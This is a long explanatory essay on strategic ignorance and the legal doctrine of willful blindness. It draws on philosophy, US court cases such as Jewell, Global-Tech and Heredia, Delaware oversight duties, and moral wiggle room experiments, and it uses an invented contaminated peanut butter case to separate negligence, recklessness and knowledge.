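# Strategic ignorance and willful blindness: judging whether insiders chose not to learn about a risk

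## What it means to choose not to know about a risk

Strategic ignorance means not seeking information that one could get, because having it would harm one's interests or self-image. Examples are a patient who avoids the doctor for fear of the diagnosis, and an executive who presses subordinates for results but lets them know he would rather not hear how they got them. Scholars use a confusing number of names for this behavior. The philosopher Wieland treats willful, affected, motivated and strategic ignorance as one concept with a history that goes back at least to Aquinas. In the related field of agnotology, historians study how people produce and maintain ignorance, sometimes deliberately. The narrower legal doctrine of willful blindness treats people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

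The patient who chooses not to know about a risk mostly harms himself. That choice matters more when it is made by an interested insider, meaning someone inside a company or industry who gains if people think its product is safe and who is in a position to find out whether it is. Insiders have better access to the facts than anyone outside, and more reason to avoid learning them. Once the harm comes out, a juror, regulator or reporter has to work out what the insider had in mind. An insider who suspected a problem and did not look into it belongs neither with those who knew and lied nor with those who honestly believed that nothing was wrong, though it is tempting to sort everyone into those two groups.

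### Between knowing and believing

The standard example comes from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. A friend who had visited a concentration camp, probably Auschwitz, advised him never to accept an invitation to inspect one. Speer wrote that he did not question the friend, Himmler or Hitler, and did not investigate, "for I did not want to know what was happening there." Kevin Lynch's *Willful Ignorance and Self-Deception* uses the passage to argue that willful ignorance involves suspicion, strong or weak. If Speer had known that the camps were extermination facilities, he would not have been ignorant, and if he had been confident that they were not, he would have had nothing to avoid finding out. A willfully ignorant person is aware of not knowing and deliberately keeps it that way.

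A person must also have good grounds for the suspicion to count as willfully ignorant. Lynch imagines a hypochondriac who comes to fear a fatal disease after a fortune-teller's warning and an alarming article, and who then avoids the doctor. He does have the disease, but Lynch does not count him as willfully ignorant, because nothing he had learned would lead anyone to expect him to get a test.

Writers disagree about whether the avoidance has to be conscious. Lynch thinks it does, while Williams (2020), in *Motivated ignorance, rationality, and democratic politics*, uses a wider notion that includes people in denial, who do not notice how their motives influence them. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, describes a borderline case, a frequent flyer who has an inkling that his trips matter for the climate, avoids the emissions figures that might confirm it, and enjoys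 hearing how efficient planes have become. He may never have told himself why he skips one kind of article and reads the other. An observer can fairly call this strategic ignorance, but it would be harder to prove that he did it deliberately, as a court would require.

Not knowing can give people plausible deniability toward others and let them keep a good opinion of themselves, according to *You Oughta Know*, a philosophy paper on whether some knowledge is morally mandatory. Economists use the term "moral wiggle room" for uncertainty about the effects of an act that lets a person behave selfishly without seeming selfish.

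### What strategic ignorance is not

An insider who conceals a risk has the facts and keeps them from other people, while a willfully ignorant insider avoids learning them. Spiekermann distinguishes the two by whether someone manipulates another person's beliefs or his own. Both can happen in one company at once, as when a technician holds a bad result and her director has told her not to send him any. Someone who knew about a risk can also benefit from claiming that he merely failed to ask, and it is disputed whether Speer knew as little as he claimed. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025), a review of experiments, reports that observers blame the willfully ignorant less than people who act with full knowledge, but more than people who are ignorant by accident. Saying "I never looked" may therefore be less damaging than admitting knowledge, so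 the claim needs checking against the files as much as "I never knew" does.

Motivated belief is a sincere belief shaped by the holder's wishes and held after the evidence has arrived. A self-deceived manager has read the injury reports and explained them away by deciding that customers misused the product or that there were too few cases to mean anything. Lynch suggests that we blame such people roughly as we blame the negligent, because they cannot be fully aware of fooling themselves, whereas someone who declines to look can be fully aware of doing so. He also allows that one state may turn into the other. A manager who has shipped twenty suspect batches without a complaint may by now sincerely believe that there was never a problem. A juror therefore has to ask what the manager suspected on each date when she could have looked.

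Most ignorance has an innocent explanation. Finding things out takes time and money, and ignorance is rational when they outweigh the benefit of knowing. The economist Anthony Downs explained uninformed voters this way in 1957. One vote hardly ever decides anything, so studying the issues isn't worth the voter's trouble. Williams distinguishes this burden of acquiring knowledge from the burden of having it. Many people at risk for Huntington's disease or HIV refuse tests that are free, accurate and anonymous, so the price of the test can't explain their refusal. The distinction needs care when applied to companies, because Downs considers only the burdens and benefits to the voter. An insider who considered only her own would find nearly every unwelcome test a waste of money. Rational ignorance excuses her only if the answer was not worth the time and money to anyone, including customers.

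Finally, there may be no way to find out about a risk, or nobody may suspect that there is anything to find. Lynch adds the case where finding out is possible but far too demanding. In a related case, a shopper wonders whether his toothbrush comes from a villainous corporation. He could look it up in minutes, but if he owes that effort for the toothbrush, he owes it for everything else in the cart. A manufacturer can't use this excuse for its own product as a whole, but I think it can fairly use it for the thousands of remote hazards one could imagine in that product, until evidence points to a particular one.

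### Negligence, recklessness and knowledge

Lawyers grade what a person had in mind on a ladder. In the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes from the American Law Institute, the bottom rung is negligence: the person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and was not. A reckless person was aware of such a risk and went ahead anyway. In both cases the lapse has to be a gross one, well beyond an ordinary slip. A person acts knowingly when aware that the relevant fact exists, or that the harm is practically certain to follow. (Purpose, wanting the harm, stands above all of these and seldom comes up with dangerous products, whose makers would usually prefer them safe.)

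In everyday use, people often blur these levels of culpability. Kirfel and colleagues give the example of a U.S. Senate hearing in April 2018, held after news that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained Facebook users' data. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, admitted that the company should have been aware of the breach, which amounts to admitting negligence. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that it was "in effect willful blindness" and then that it was "heedless and reckless." By Zuckerberg's account, nobody at Facebook saw the risk. If the company was reckless, somebody saw the risk and carried on. If it was willfully blind, somebody thought misuse was likely and deliberately avoided confirming it.

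How the law classifies strategic ignorance depends on how strongly the insider suspected harm. If the insider thought harm was highly probable, avoiding the facts may count as willful blindness, which the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) places above recklessness and close to actual knowledge. If the suspicion was weaker, the same avoidance may be reckless, because the insider was aware of a risk and carried on. If the suspicion was very faint, the insider may not be legally liable at all, however calculated the avoidance was.

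### Four questions for judging an insider

Four questions separate strategic ignorance from the things that resemble it:

1. Was there a live suspicion of harm?
2. Was there a way to find out that was cheap against the stakes?
3. Did the insider decline that way, block it, stop it, or design it to fail?
4. Would the insider have taken it if the answer could not have hurt the insider?

These conditions mostly follow Lynch's analysis, with two departures. Lynch requires that the suspected thing be true, because he holds that one can only be ignorant of truths. That requirement is dropped here because a regulator who inspects a plant before anyone falls ill cannot yet know whether the suspicion is true, and a manager who refuses a test makes the same choice whether or not it would have come back clean. Lynch also requires that the person ought to know, or arguably ought to, so as to exclude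 cases like that of a father who stays away from court while witnesses describe how a killer treated his daughter. For an interested insider, this needs no separate requirement, because the stakes already give the insider a duty to find out. On Spiekermann's account, people have a duty to inquire when the evidence is easy to get and would allow a well-meaning person to act better, and an insider who can test a product that strangers will use is plainly in that position.

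In experiments that Kirfel and colleagues review, ordinary people blamed someone less for not getting information when it was hard to get.

Besides refusing to investigate, an insider can avoid learning about a risk by commissioning a study that is too short or too small to detect the harm, or by sampling the part of the product least likely to show it. This is harder to recognize as avoidance than a missing study, because it produces a report with a reassuring result.

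### The contaminated batch

In an invented case, a manager runs a plant that makes peanut butter. On Monday a line worker tells her that rain has been dripping through the roof onto the belt where the roasted nuts cool. The manager knows that water there can bring salmonella. A laboratory test would cost $200 and give a result on Wednesday. The batch of 10,000 jars ships on Friday. If the test found salmonella, she would have to destroy the batch and would lose her annual bonus. She does not send a sample. The batch is contaminated, and forty people fall ill. A colleague later testifies that the manager said, "If we test it, we'll have to do something about it."

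She had grounds for suspicion and a cheap test available, but she chose not to run it, and her own remark suggests why. This is strategic ignorance. Whether it is also willful blindness depends on how likely she thought contamination was, which the story doesn't specify. Each row below changes only one part of the story.

| What changes | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Nobody mentions the leak, and she has skipped the monthly roof inspection that would have revealed it. | Negligence. She suspected nothing, but should have. |
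| Nobody mentions the leak, and it lies behind a panel that no reasonable inspection would open. | Innocent ignorance. |
| She sends a sample, reads the bad result, files it and ships. | Concealment. She knew. |
| She sends a jar that the line filled before the rain began. | Still strategic ignorance. She designed the test to fail. |
| She fills in the laboratory form, forgets to hand over the jar, and takes the silence for a clean result. | Negligence. She meant to find out. |
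| She looks at the damp nuts and persuades herself that the roasting, which came earlier, has dealt with any bacteria. | Motivated belief, and probably negligence as well. |

Now suppose that no laboratory can test for this contaminant in under a year. The manager can no longer find out whether the jars are safe, so her ignorance is not strategic. But she still knows about the leak, and she may well be reckless if she ships the jars, because being unable to test them does not justify treating them as safe.

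Suppose instead that the company insures every batch, her bonus is safe, and a bad result would not hurt her, but she still does not bother to send the sample. Her motive is now indifference or laziness, so this is not strategic ignorance. Her level of legal fault may be the same as before, because she was aware of the risk and shipped anyway. Motive still matters for the remedy, because a checklist might be enough for a lazy manager, while one who fears the result will find a way around the checklist for as long as the result can hurt her. Motive also bears on whether she avoided the answer deliberately, and willful blindness depends on that.

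### Why the motive is hardest to prove

Suspicion, cost and avoidance usually leave traces. The line worker remembers the conversation, the laboratory publishes its prices, and the log has no entry for that week. Motive is harder to establish because it depends on what the manager would have done in a situation that never arose. Laziness, a tight budget and fear of the answer all produce the same empty log. Motives also mix, and even the insider may not know their own. Williams gives the example of bystanders to the Holocaust who tried to stay ignorant of atrocities in their own communities, perhaps to avoid later accountability, to protect their consciences, or both. He concludes that we will likely never know.

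If the test were free, someone who skipped it because of the price would take it, but someone who fears the answer would not. If the test kept its price but the answer were harmless to the insider, the person who fears the answer would take it. Real events sometimes come close to one of these cases. A university may have offered to run the test for free and received no reply. The manager may have sent samples promptly whenever a supplier would have to pay for a bad batch, and stopped only when the loss would fall on her. Neither fact is conclusive (the supplier's contract may have required those samples), but each makes laziness a much less likely explanation.

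Jurors may also confuse this question with whether the insider would have gone ahead even with full knowledge. Some legal theorists think that a willfully ignorant wrongdoer is as culpable as a knowing one only if he would have done so. In an experiment that Kirfel and colleagues ran with Xenia Bunk, participants read about a chief executive who launched a harmful product without knowing about the harm. When he had chosen not to know, they thought it more likely that he would have launched it anyway. This inference is somewhat reasonable, since people have little use for information that would not change their decision. But others avoid information because it would change their decision. Speer wrote that he feared discovering something that "might have made me turn from my course," and Williams describes a wife who will not face her husband's affair because she would then have to leave him.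 An unsent sample is therefore weak evidence that the manager would have shipped jars she knew to be contaminated.

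## How courts decide whether someone was willfully blind

Many laws punish only people who acted knowingly. A manager who ships contaminated jars without having a sample tested can defend herself against such a charge by saying she did not know. Courts developed the doctrine of willful blindness to answer that defense. Prosecutors don't need the doctrine where the law requires only recklessness.

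### From shut eyes to a definition of knowledge

The doctrine goes back to an English case, *Regina v. Sleep* (1861). Sleep, an ironmonger, had a cask of copper, some of it stamped with the mark of government stores. The jury thought he could have found out about the mark but did not think he knew of it. The judges overturned his conviction because the jury had found neither that he knew nor that he had willfully abstained from finding out.

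American judges soon adopted the idea. In 1882 a federal judge in New Jersey told a jury that a person may not "close his eyes, when he pleases, upon all sources of information" and then plead ignorance. In *Spurr v. United States* (1899), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law against willfully certifying a check that the customer's account could not cover. The Court said a bank officer would break this law if he "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the customer had the money.

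The leading modern case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered to sell Jewell and a friend marijuana, and then offered $100 to drive a car across the border. The friend refused because it didn't sound right, but Jewell accepted. He checked the glove compartment, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed a secret compartment that he did not try to open. It held 110 pounds of marijuana. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the drugs, provided his ignorance came entirely from a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth."

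The appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable and that people ordinarily claim to "know" things they are less than certain of. It also worried that, under a stricter rule, many drug couriers could truthfully testify that they had never confirmed what they were carrying, and jurors who believed them would have to acquit.

Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented with three colleagues. He imagined a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may intend to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it highly probable that the package contains drugs. The instruction at Jewell's trial omitted that condition. The trial judge also did not tell jurors to acquit if Jewell actually believed that the car contained no drugs, so they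 might have convicted him merely because a reasonable man would have searched harder.

Kennedy preferred the definition in section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, which treats someone who sees a "high probability" that a fact is true as knowing it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist." The exception protects people with a sincere motivated belief, such as the manager who has persuaded herself that roasting killed the bacteria. However, the section does not mention avoidance. A manager who thinks it highly probable that her jars are contaminated "knows" it under this definition, even if no laboratory could have tested them and she had nothing to avoid. Simons (2022), in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*, therefore calls it highly misleading to treat section 2.02(7) as a version of willful blindness, as many courts do.

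Jurors may also struggle with the phrase "high probability," which courts typically leave undefined. Simons is nearly certain that the Code's drafters meant more than 50%, because they distinguished a high probability from the "substantial" risk that makes someone reckless. He doubts that most courts realize this. A juror who convicts because the manager saw a 20% chance of contamination has probably mistaken recklessness for knowledge.

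Simons adds that courts have applied the doctrine to facts that exist when the defendant acts, such as drugs in a trunk, but not to results, such as a death. A prosecutor could therefore argue that the manager was willfully blind to the salmonella in the jars, but arguing that she was willfully blind to the illnesses that followed would be novel.

### The copied fryer

In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court stated the test that lawyers now cite most often. SEB, a French company, had patented a home deep fryer whose outer surface stays cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam ordered fryers from Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and sold the copies to Sunbeam, which undercut SEB's price in the United States. SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing others to infringe its patent, and the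 Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued Sunbeam.

The Court held that willful blindness could take the place of knowledge, and set out two requirements:

1. The defendant must "subjectively believe" that the fact in question is highly probable. It is not enough that a reasonable person would have believed it.
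2. The defendant must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact."

I will call these two requirements belief and avoidance. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha showed deliberate indifference to a known risk that a patent existed. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too weak on both requirements, because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and someone can be indifferent without actively trying to stay ignorant. It still upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, finding enough evidence for a jury to conclude that the company was willfully blind even under the stricter test.

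Most of the evidence bears on whether Pentalpha believed the fryer was probably patented, though the Court did not sort it by requirement. SEB's fryer was new to the American market and its sales were growing. John Sham, Pentalpha's chief executive, testified that the company had done market research and gathered as much information as it could. Pentalpha then copied all the fryer's working parts, which suggests that it thought the technology was advanced and valuable. Companies tend to patent such technology, and Sham was well placed to know that because he was a named inventor on many U.S. patents.

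The fryer that Pentalpha copied had no U.S. patent markings, but Sham knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack them, so their absence gave him no reason to think that SEB had no patent. The Court also found it revealing that Pentalpha chose to copy an overseas model. That could be evidence of avoidance if Sham picked the model so that he would not see a patent number. It is rather weak evidence, since a Hong Kong company has ordinary reasons to buy a fryer in Hong Kong.

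The best evidence that Sham avoided learning about SEB's patent is that he did not tell Pentalpha's attorney the fryer was a copy of SEB's. Pentalpha had hired the attorney to check whether it could sell the fryer without infringing anyone's patent. The attorney did not find SEB's patent, and in August 1997 he wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha started selling to Sunbeam that month. The Court could think of no reason for Sham to withhold the information except to be able to claim ignorance later. When asked whether the attorney would have done better had he known, Sham answered only that patent searches are not easy and that this was why he hired attorneys.

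The Court upheld the verdict, but that is a less reliable sign of strong evidence than it may seem. The Court viewed the evidence in the light most favorable to SEB, as appeals courts do after a jury verdict. The trial judge had also instructed the jurors under a looser standard, so they never heard the two requirements. The Court declined to order a new trial because Pentalpha had not challenged those instructions on its first appeal.

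Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, was the only dissenter. He repeated his view from *Jewell* that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that judges should not extend a statute to people who are just as blameworthy as those it covers. A person can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it does not. He also doubted that the doctrine was necessary, because jurors already infer knowledge from conduct. He thought that the copying and the silence toward the lawyer might suggest that Pentalpha actually knew. He also objected that the Court seemed to be endorsing the doctrine for all federal crimes that require knowledge without having heard from criminal defense lawyers. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) likewise noted that the decision could apply to all those crimes.

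Proving willful blindness does not make a defendant liable where proving knowledge would not. In March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed a billion-dollar copyright verdict against the internet provider Cox, whose customers had pirated music. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) explains that the Court held a provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing. A plaintiff who showed that a provider had deliberately avoided learning about its customers' piracy would therefore still lose, unless the provider had also induced the piracy or tailored its service to it.

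### Not asking, and blocking the answer

Suppose the manager hears about the leak, thinks the nuts are probably contaminated, and either says nothing or tells the laboratory to stop sending her results. She stays ignorant in both cases, but only stopping the results is clearly a "deliberate action" to avoid learning. The *Global-Tech* wording favors a manager who simply does not ask, because the Court required active efforts to stay ignorant.

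Some courts have been less demanding. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, has held that either overt physical acts or "psychological avoidance," in which a person suppresses his own curiosity by an effort of will, can be enough. Simons finds this troubling, since jurors might convict someone merely for not asking a question. The Seventh Circuit's own judges have noted that an effort not to be curious looks exactly like a lack of curiosity. In one case the court said that the law does not require every defendant to be inquisitive.

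In *United States v. Macias* (2015), the Seventh Circuit distinguished deliberate ignorance from a mere failure to ask. Macias smuggled money from the United States to Mexico, and prosecutors said he had deliberately avoided learning that it came from a drug operation. The court held that his failure to ask was not deliberate ignorance, because he had no need to know where the money came from. But it added that not asking can sometimes be unnatural, "a ducking of responsibility, a violation of duty," and might then be equivalent to evasive action. By that reasoning, a failure to ask is stronger evidence of willful blindness when asking is part of the person's job, as it is for a plant manager who must know whether the food is safe.

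Legislatures can settle this by statute. For environmental crimes, Minnesota lets prosecutors prove knowledge with evidence that a person "took affirmative steps" to shield himself from relevant information. This clearly covers a manager who keeps results from reaching him, but probably not one who never asks for them.

It is unclear how much *Global-Tech* changed in practice. Lawyers at the firm Miller & Chevalier pointed out that few if any courts had previously required separate proof of deliberate actions. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) complains that appeals courts have been reluctant to apply the stricter test in criminal cases. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction for trial judges, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, covers whether the defendant "deliberately avoided learning the truth" and does not mention actions, but it includes both safeguards that Kennedy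 wanted in *Jewell*. The Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge from a defendant named Cardoza, who argued that the instruction departs from *Global-Tech*.

Courts continue to approve these instructions, which many lawyers call "ostrich instructions." On July 1, 2026, the Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld their use in a trial for conspiracy and for filing false reports of cash transactions. In August the Seventh Circuit affirmed a chiropractor's conviction for healthcare fraud, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Musselman* (2026). Her jury had been instructed that it could find she knew about the fraud if she took deliberate action to avoid discovering it. North Carolina, however, rejects willful blindness altogether, and Simons reports that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., may not recognize it.

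### Whether the reason for avoidance matters

Courts also disagree about whether the prosecutor must show why the defendant avoided the truth. The main case is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson when Border Patrol agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, packed in dryer sheets. She had noticed a detergent smell before the trip and asked her aunt about it, but did not believe the explanation. Her mother was nervous on the drive and carried a lot of cash despite having no job. Heredia testified that she became suspicious only after the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to stop. She argued that willful blindness should require a motive to avoid criminal liability, and that her own motive was safety.

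The majority held that the prosecutor need not prove any such motive. In its view, the word "deliberately" already protects people in Heredia's position, because a choice made under coercion or in an emergency is not deliberate. The jurors could believe she didn't know about the drugs and still disbelieve her account of when she became suspicious.

Judge Andrew Kleinfeld agreed that the conviction should stand but thought the majority's rule covered too many people. FedEx knows that some of its packages must contain drugs, but it does not open them all, because that would take time and money and offend customers. Someone driving his aging hippy mother to Thanksgiving dinner does not search her suitcase. Kleinfeld argued that neither "knowingly" carries drugs, and that jurors should convict only if the defendant stayed ignorant to be able to deny knowledge later.

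FedEx may be a poor example, since it presumably doesn't think it highly probable that any particular package contains drugs. But the objection is serious for companies that make risky products. A manufacturer might skip a study because it costs too much, even though it thinks the study would probably find harm. Under the majority's rule, jurors could call this willful blindness. Under Kleinfeld's, they would have to decide whether the manufacturer was saving money or avoiding liability, which is the question about motive that is hard to answer from the files.

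Simons lists the First and Eleventh Circuits as courts that appear to require a motive to avoid liability, although he thinks the differences between circuits have narrowed since *Global-Tech*. In that case, the Supreme Court did not require proof of motive, but it relied on Sham having no reason to mislead his lawyer other than to avoid liability. So even where a prosecutor does not have to prove motive, it may be the best evidence that someone deliberately avoided learning the truth.

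### Are the willfully blind as blameworthy as those who know?

The main justification for the doctrine is that a willfully blind person is as blameworthy as one who knows. This is not obvious. The philosopher and lawyer Alexander Sarch points out that if two people commit the same act, the one more confident that it is criminal is normally more culpable. A courier who is almost certain that his package contains drugs is more culpable than one who thinks there is a 20% chance. A willfully blind person is less certain than someone who knows, so if the two are equally blameworthy, something else about him must make up the difference.

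Simons describes willful blindness as recklessness plus a culpable motive for staying ignorant. On this view, someone who could not find out, or who feared violence if she investigated, may be reckless but is not willfully blind. This also makes the doctrine's justification depend on motive, which courts such as the Ninth Circuit do not require prosecutors to prove.

Douglas Husak and Craig Callender's 1994 article is among the best-known criticisms of blaming willfully blind people and knowing ones equally. They argue that willfully blind people are sometimes less culpable than knowing ones and sometimes more. They would require people to take reasonable steps to learn the facts, but punish those who fail to do so less than those who know. Deborah Hellman gives the example of a lawyer who doubts her client's planned testimony but, out of professional obligation, does not investigate. It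 would be strange to treat her as if she had knowingly helped him lie.

Sarch's own example is a drug company that suspects its drug harms a small number of patients. It decides not to study the risk, because the delay would deprive many other patients of a substantial benefit. Sarch argues that even if this decision is wrong, it is nearly justified, so the company is less culpable than one that sells the drug knowing that a few patients will suffer severely. I find this persuasive only if the delay would hurt patients and the company actually decided for that reason, since any company can claim that it skipped a study to avoid making its customers wait.

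Defenders of the doctrine have two main replies. Sarch would limit it to people who breached a duty to inform themselves before acting, which would exclude Hellman's lawyer but still cover most insiders. Gideon Yaffe argues that refusing to inquire can show as much disregard for other people as acting with knowledge does. Judging defendants instead by what they would have done had they known gives an odd result, because a manager who avoided the test for fear that it would make her stop then counts as less culpable than one who would have shipped the jars anyway.

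In the experiments that Kirfel and colleagues review, ordinary people's judgments do not support equal blame either. A more practical argument for the doctrine is that, without it, sophisticated defendants could arrange never to know anything incriminating. Simons accepts this concern about deterrence and proof, but it would justify the doctrine even if the willfully blind were less blameworthy than those who know. He concludes that the doctrine is defensible in principle, but that courts should narrow it drastically, or preferably suspend it, until research shows that jurors can apply it accurately.

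Judges also disagree about whether courts or Congress should decide that willful ignorance is punishable. Judge Susan Graber, dissenting in *Heredia*, noted that Congress had written "having reasonable cause to believe" into neighboring drug offenses but not into the one Heredia was charged with. If Congress wanted to punish willful ignorance, she argued, it knew how to say so. The majority replied that Congress had amended the drug law many times since *Jewell* without rejecting it. Graber's textual argument seems stronger to me, because legislators may leave a court decision alone for many reasons, including never having thought about it. But she was in the minority, and jurors have to follow the instruction they receive.

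### When one employee suspects and another decides

*Global-Tech* was an easy case in one respect, because Sham ran the company and the jury could find that he both held the necessary belief and avoided confirming it. Larger organizations divide knowledge and decisions among many people. In the peanut butter plant, suppose that the line worker knows about the leak, a chemist knows that water on roasted nuts leads to salmonella, and a manager in another city sets a shipping schedule that leaves no time for tests. Nobody is willfully blind, because no one person both thinks the jars are probably contaminated and avoids confirming it.

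Prosecutors sometimes use the "collective knowledge" doctrine, which Savage and McCrary (2012), in *The 'New' Willful Blindness Doctrine After Global-Tech*, describe as aggregating what employees know. The leading case is the First Circuit's 1987 decision in *United States v. Bank of New England*. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank failed to file the required reports. The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. The appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into small parts and should not escape liability just because no single employee held all of them.

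Other courts have resisted adding together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to let jurors do this in a case under the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly submitting false claims to the government. The court objected that a company might then be liable even if no employee knew that anything was wrong.

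Collective knowledge, the sum of what different employees know, is also a poor basis for finding willful blindness, because a particular person must have deliberately chosen to avoid the truth. Combining what the worker and the chemist know may show that the plant had all the information it needed, but not that anyone tried to keep it from being put together. To show that, an investigator has to find the person who rejected the test or told staff to stop sending reports upward, and then ask what that person believed at the time.

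An executive can make willful blindness very difficult to prove by discouraging bad news in general. If no warnings reach her, she may never come to believe that any particular harm is highly probable, and willful blindness requires that belief.

Corporate law partly fills this gap by requiring directors to set up a way of finding out. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court reviewed the settlement of a shareholder lawsuit against the directors of a healthcare company that had pleaded guilty to a felony over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach this duty if they completely fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and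 then consciously fail to monitor it. The standard is hard for shareholders to meet because they must show bad faith, and an inadequate system alone does not prove it.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to continue against directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker whose listeria outbreak killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee and no regular process or schedule for discussing food safety, and that managers had received warnings that never appeared in the board's minutes. The directors answered that regulators inspected the plants and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The court held that this was not enough for a company whose most important risk was food safety. It was ruling only on the allegations, so it did not decide whether the directors were liable.

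A shareholder in such a case does not have to prove that any director suspected listeria, so the duty is useful against boards that arrange not to be told about risks. But directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, so any damages normally go to the company and not to the people who became ill. A board can also satisfy the duty with a system that passes on every test result, even if managers decide which tests to run.

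In a 2023 case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty of oversight to corporate officers, who must look for and report warning signs in their own areas. A quality officer who hears about a leaking roof must therefore report it, even if another department decided whether to ship.

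## Why people avoid learning whom they harm: the experiments

A juror can only guess whether an insider would have looked into a risk if the answer could not have hurt her. Experimenters can put one group in a situation where the answer could hurt them and a similar group in one where it could not, then compare what they do. Economists and psychologists have done this for nearly two decades with a simple game about money. The game is very different from decisions in a factory or boardroom, but it lets them test motives that a company's files rarely show.

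### A game with hidden amounts

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, put people in anonymous pairs and let one member of each pair, the decider, choose between two payments. Option A paid the decider $6 and the other person, the recipient, $1. Option B paid each of them $5. When deciders could see all the amounts, 74% chose B.

Other deciders played a version in which the experimenters hid the recipient's amounts. These deciders knew that they would get $6 from A and $5 from B. They also knew that there were two possible sets of amounts, each equally likely:

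| | If interests conflict | If interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the decider, $1 for the recipient | $6 for the decider, $5 for the recipient |
| Option B | $5 for the decider, $5 for the recipient | $5 for the decider, $1 for the recipient |

Before choosing, a decider could click a button to find out, for free, which set applied. Someone willing to give up $1 to help the recipient has good reason to click. If their interests conflict, she can choose B, and if they agree, she can take the $6 knowing it is also best for the recipient.

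Yet by Spiekermann's account, 44% of deciders did not click, and 86% of those took the $6, accepting an even chance of leaving the recipient with $1. Among the deciders who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% took the $6. Overall, when interests conflicted, 37% of deciders chose the equal split, half the share in the open version.

If people gave because they cared how much the recipient got, they would have clicked to see the amounts. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that many deciders in the open version gave mainly because they "intrinsically dislike appearing unfair, either to themselves or others." Hiding the amounts gave these people moral wiggle room, because they could take the larger sum without seeing that it hurt anyone.

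Spiekermann and Weiss offer a more charitable reading. Some people may believe that fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain that someone will lose out, and that under uncertainty they are free to look after themselves. These people do prefer fairness, but they follow a lenient version of it. The distinction matters less for an insider, because a manager who thinks she owes customers nothing until harm is certain can prevent that obligation from arising by not testing.

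### How well the result holds up

People may leave the button unclicked for reasons other than wanting to stay ignorant. Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment. People also tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful omissions, so not clicking may feel more comfortable than actively refusing to know. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment that reuses the original paper's title, designed an experiment at Emory University to remove these explanations. Each decider had to open one of two folders, one labeled as revealing the recipient's amounts and the other as not revealing them. Looking and not looking were now both actions that took the same effort and time.

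They also made the experiment double-blind. Deciders took their own money from an envelope in private and dropped the recipient's share in a box, so even the experimenters did not know who chose what. Still, 53% opened the folder that kept the amounts hidden, and all of them took the $6. Deciders split the money equally 78% of the time in the open version and 22% of the time in the hidden version when interests conflicted.

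Only 54 students took part, half of them as recipients, so one or two different choices would have changed these percentages a lot. Of the deciders who looked and found a conflict, 60% took the $6 anyway, against 25% in the original experiment. Larson and Capra could not tell whether this difference was real or due to chance. Their experiment is valuable mainly because deciders who stayed ignorant did so by opening a folder marked "do not reveal." That is closer to the "deliberate actions" that the Supreme Court required in *Global-Tech* than failing to click a button is.

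Later studies have found very different rates of avoidance. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compared 14 published studies that used the game. The share of deciders who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%, and was above a third in 11 of the studies. Some of this variation makes sense, since people avoid information less when it is cheap and when being fair costs them less, and more when they have to decide quickly or when the selfish choice is unlikely to hurt anyone.

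Other differences are still unexplained. According to an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists describe experiments in advance, 78% of deciders looked in an experiment by Lind and colleagues that closely resembled the original, and they were not significantly more selfish than deciders who saw everything from the start. Grossman and Hua also report null results in Norwegian samples and in experiments about donations and trust. In pilot studies, researchers have found that small changes in the question's wording can greatly affect how many people look.

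The result holds beyond a few rich countries. Molho and colleagues ran the game with 7,978 people in 20 countries. *Reluctant altruism* (Vu and Molho, 2025) reports that, on average, the share of generous choices was 20 percentage points lower when deciders could stay ignorant.

### Excuse-seeking or laziness

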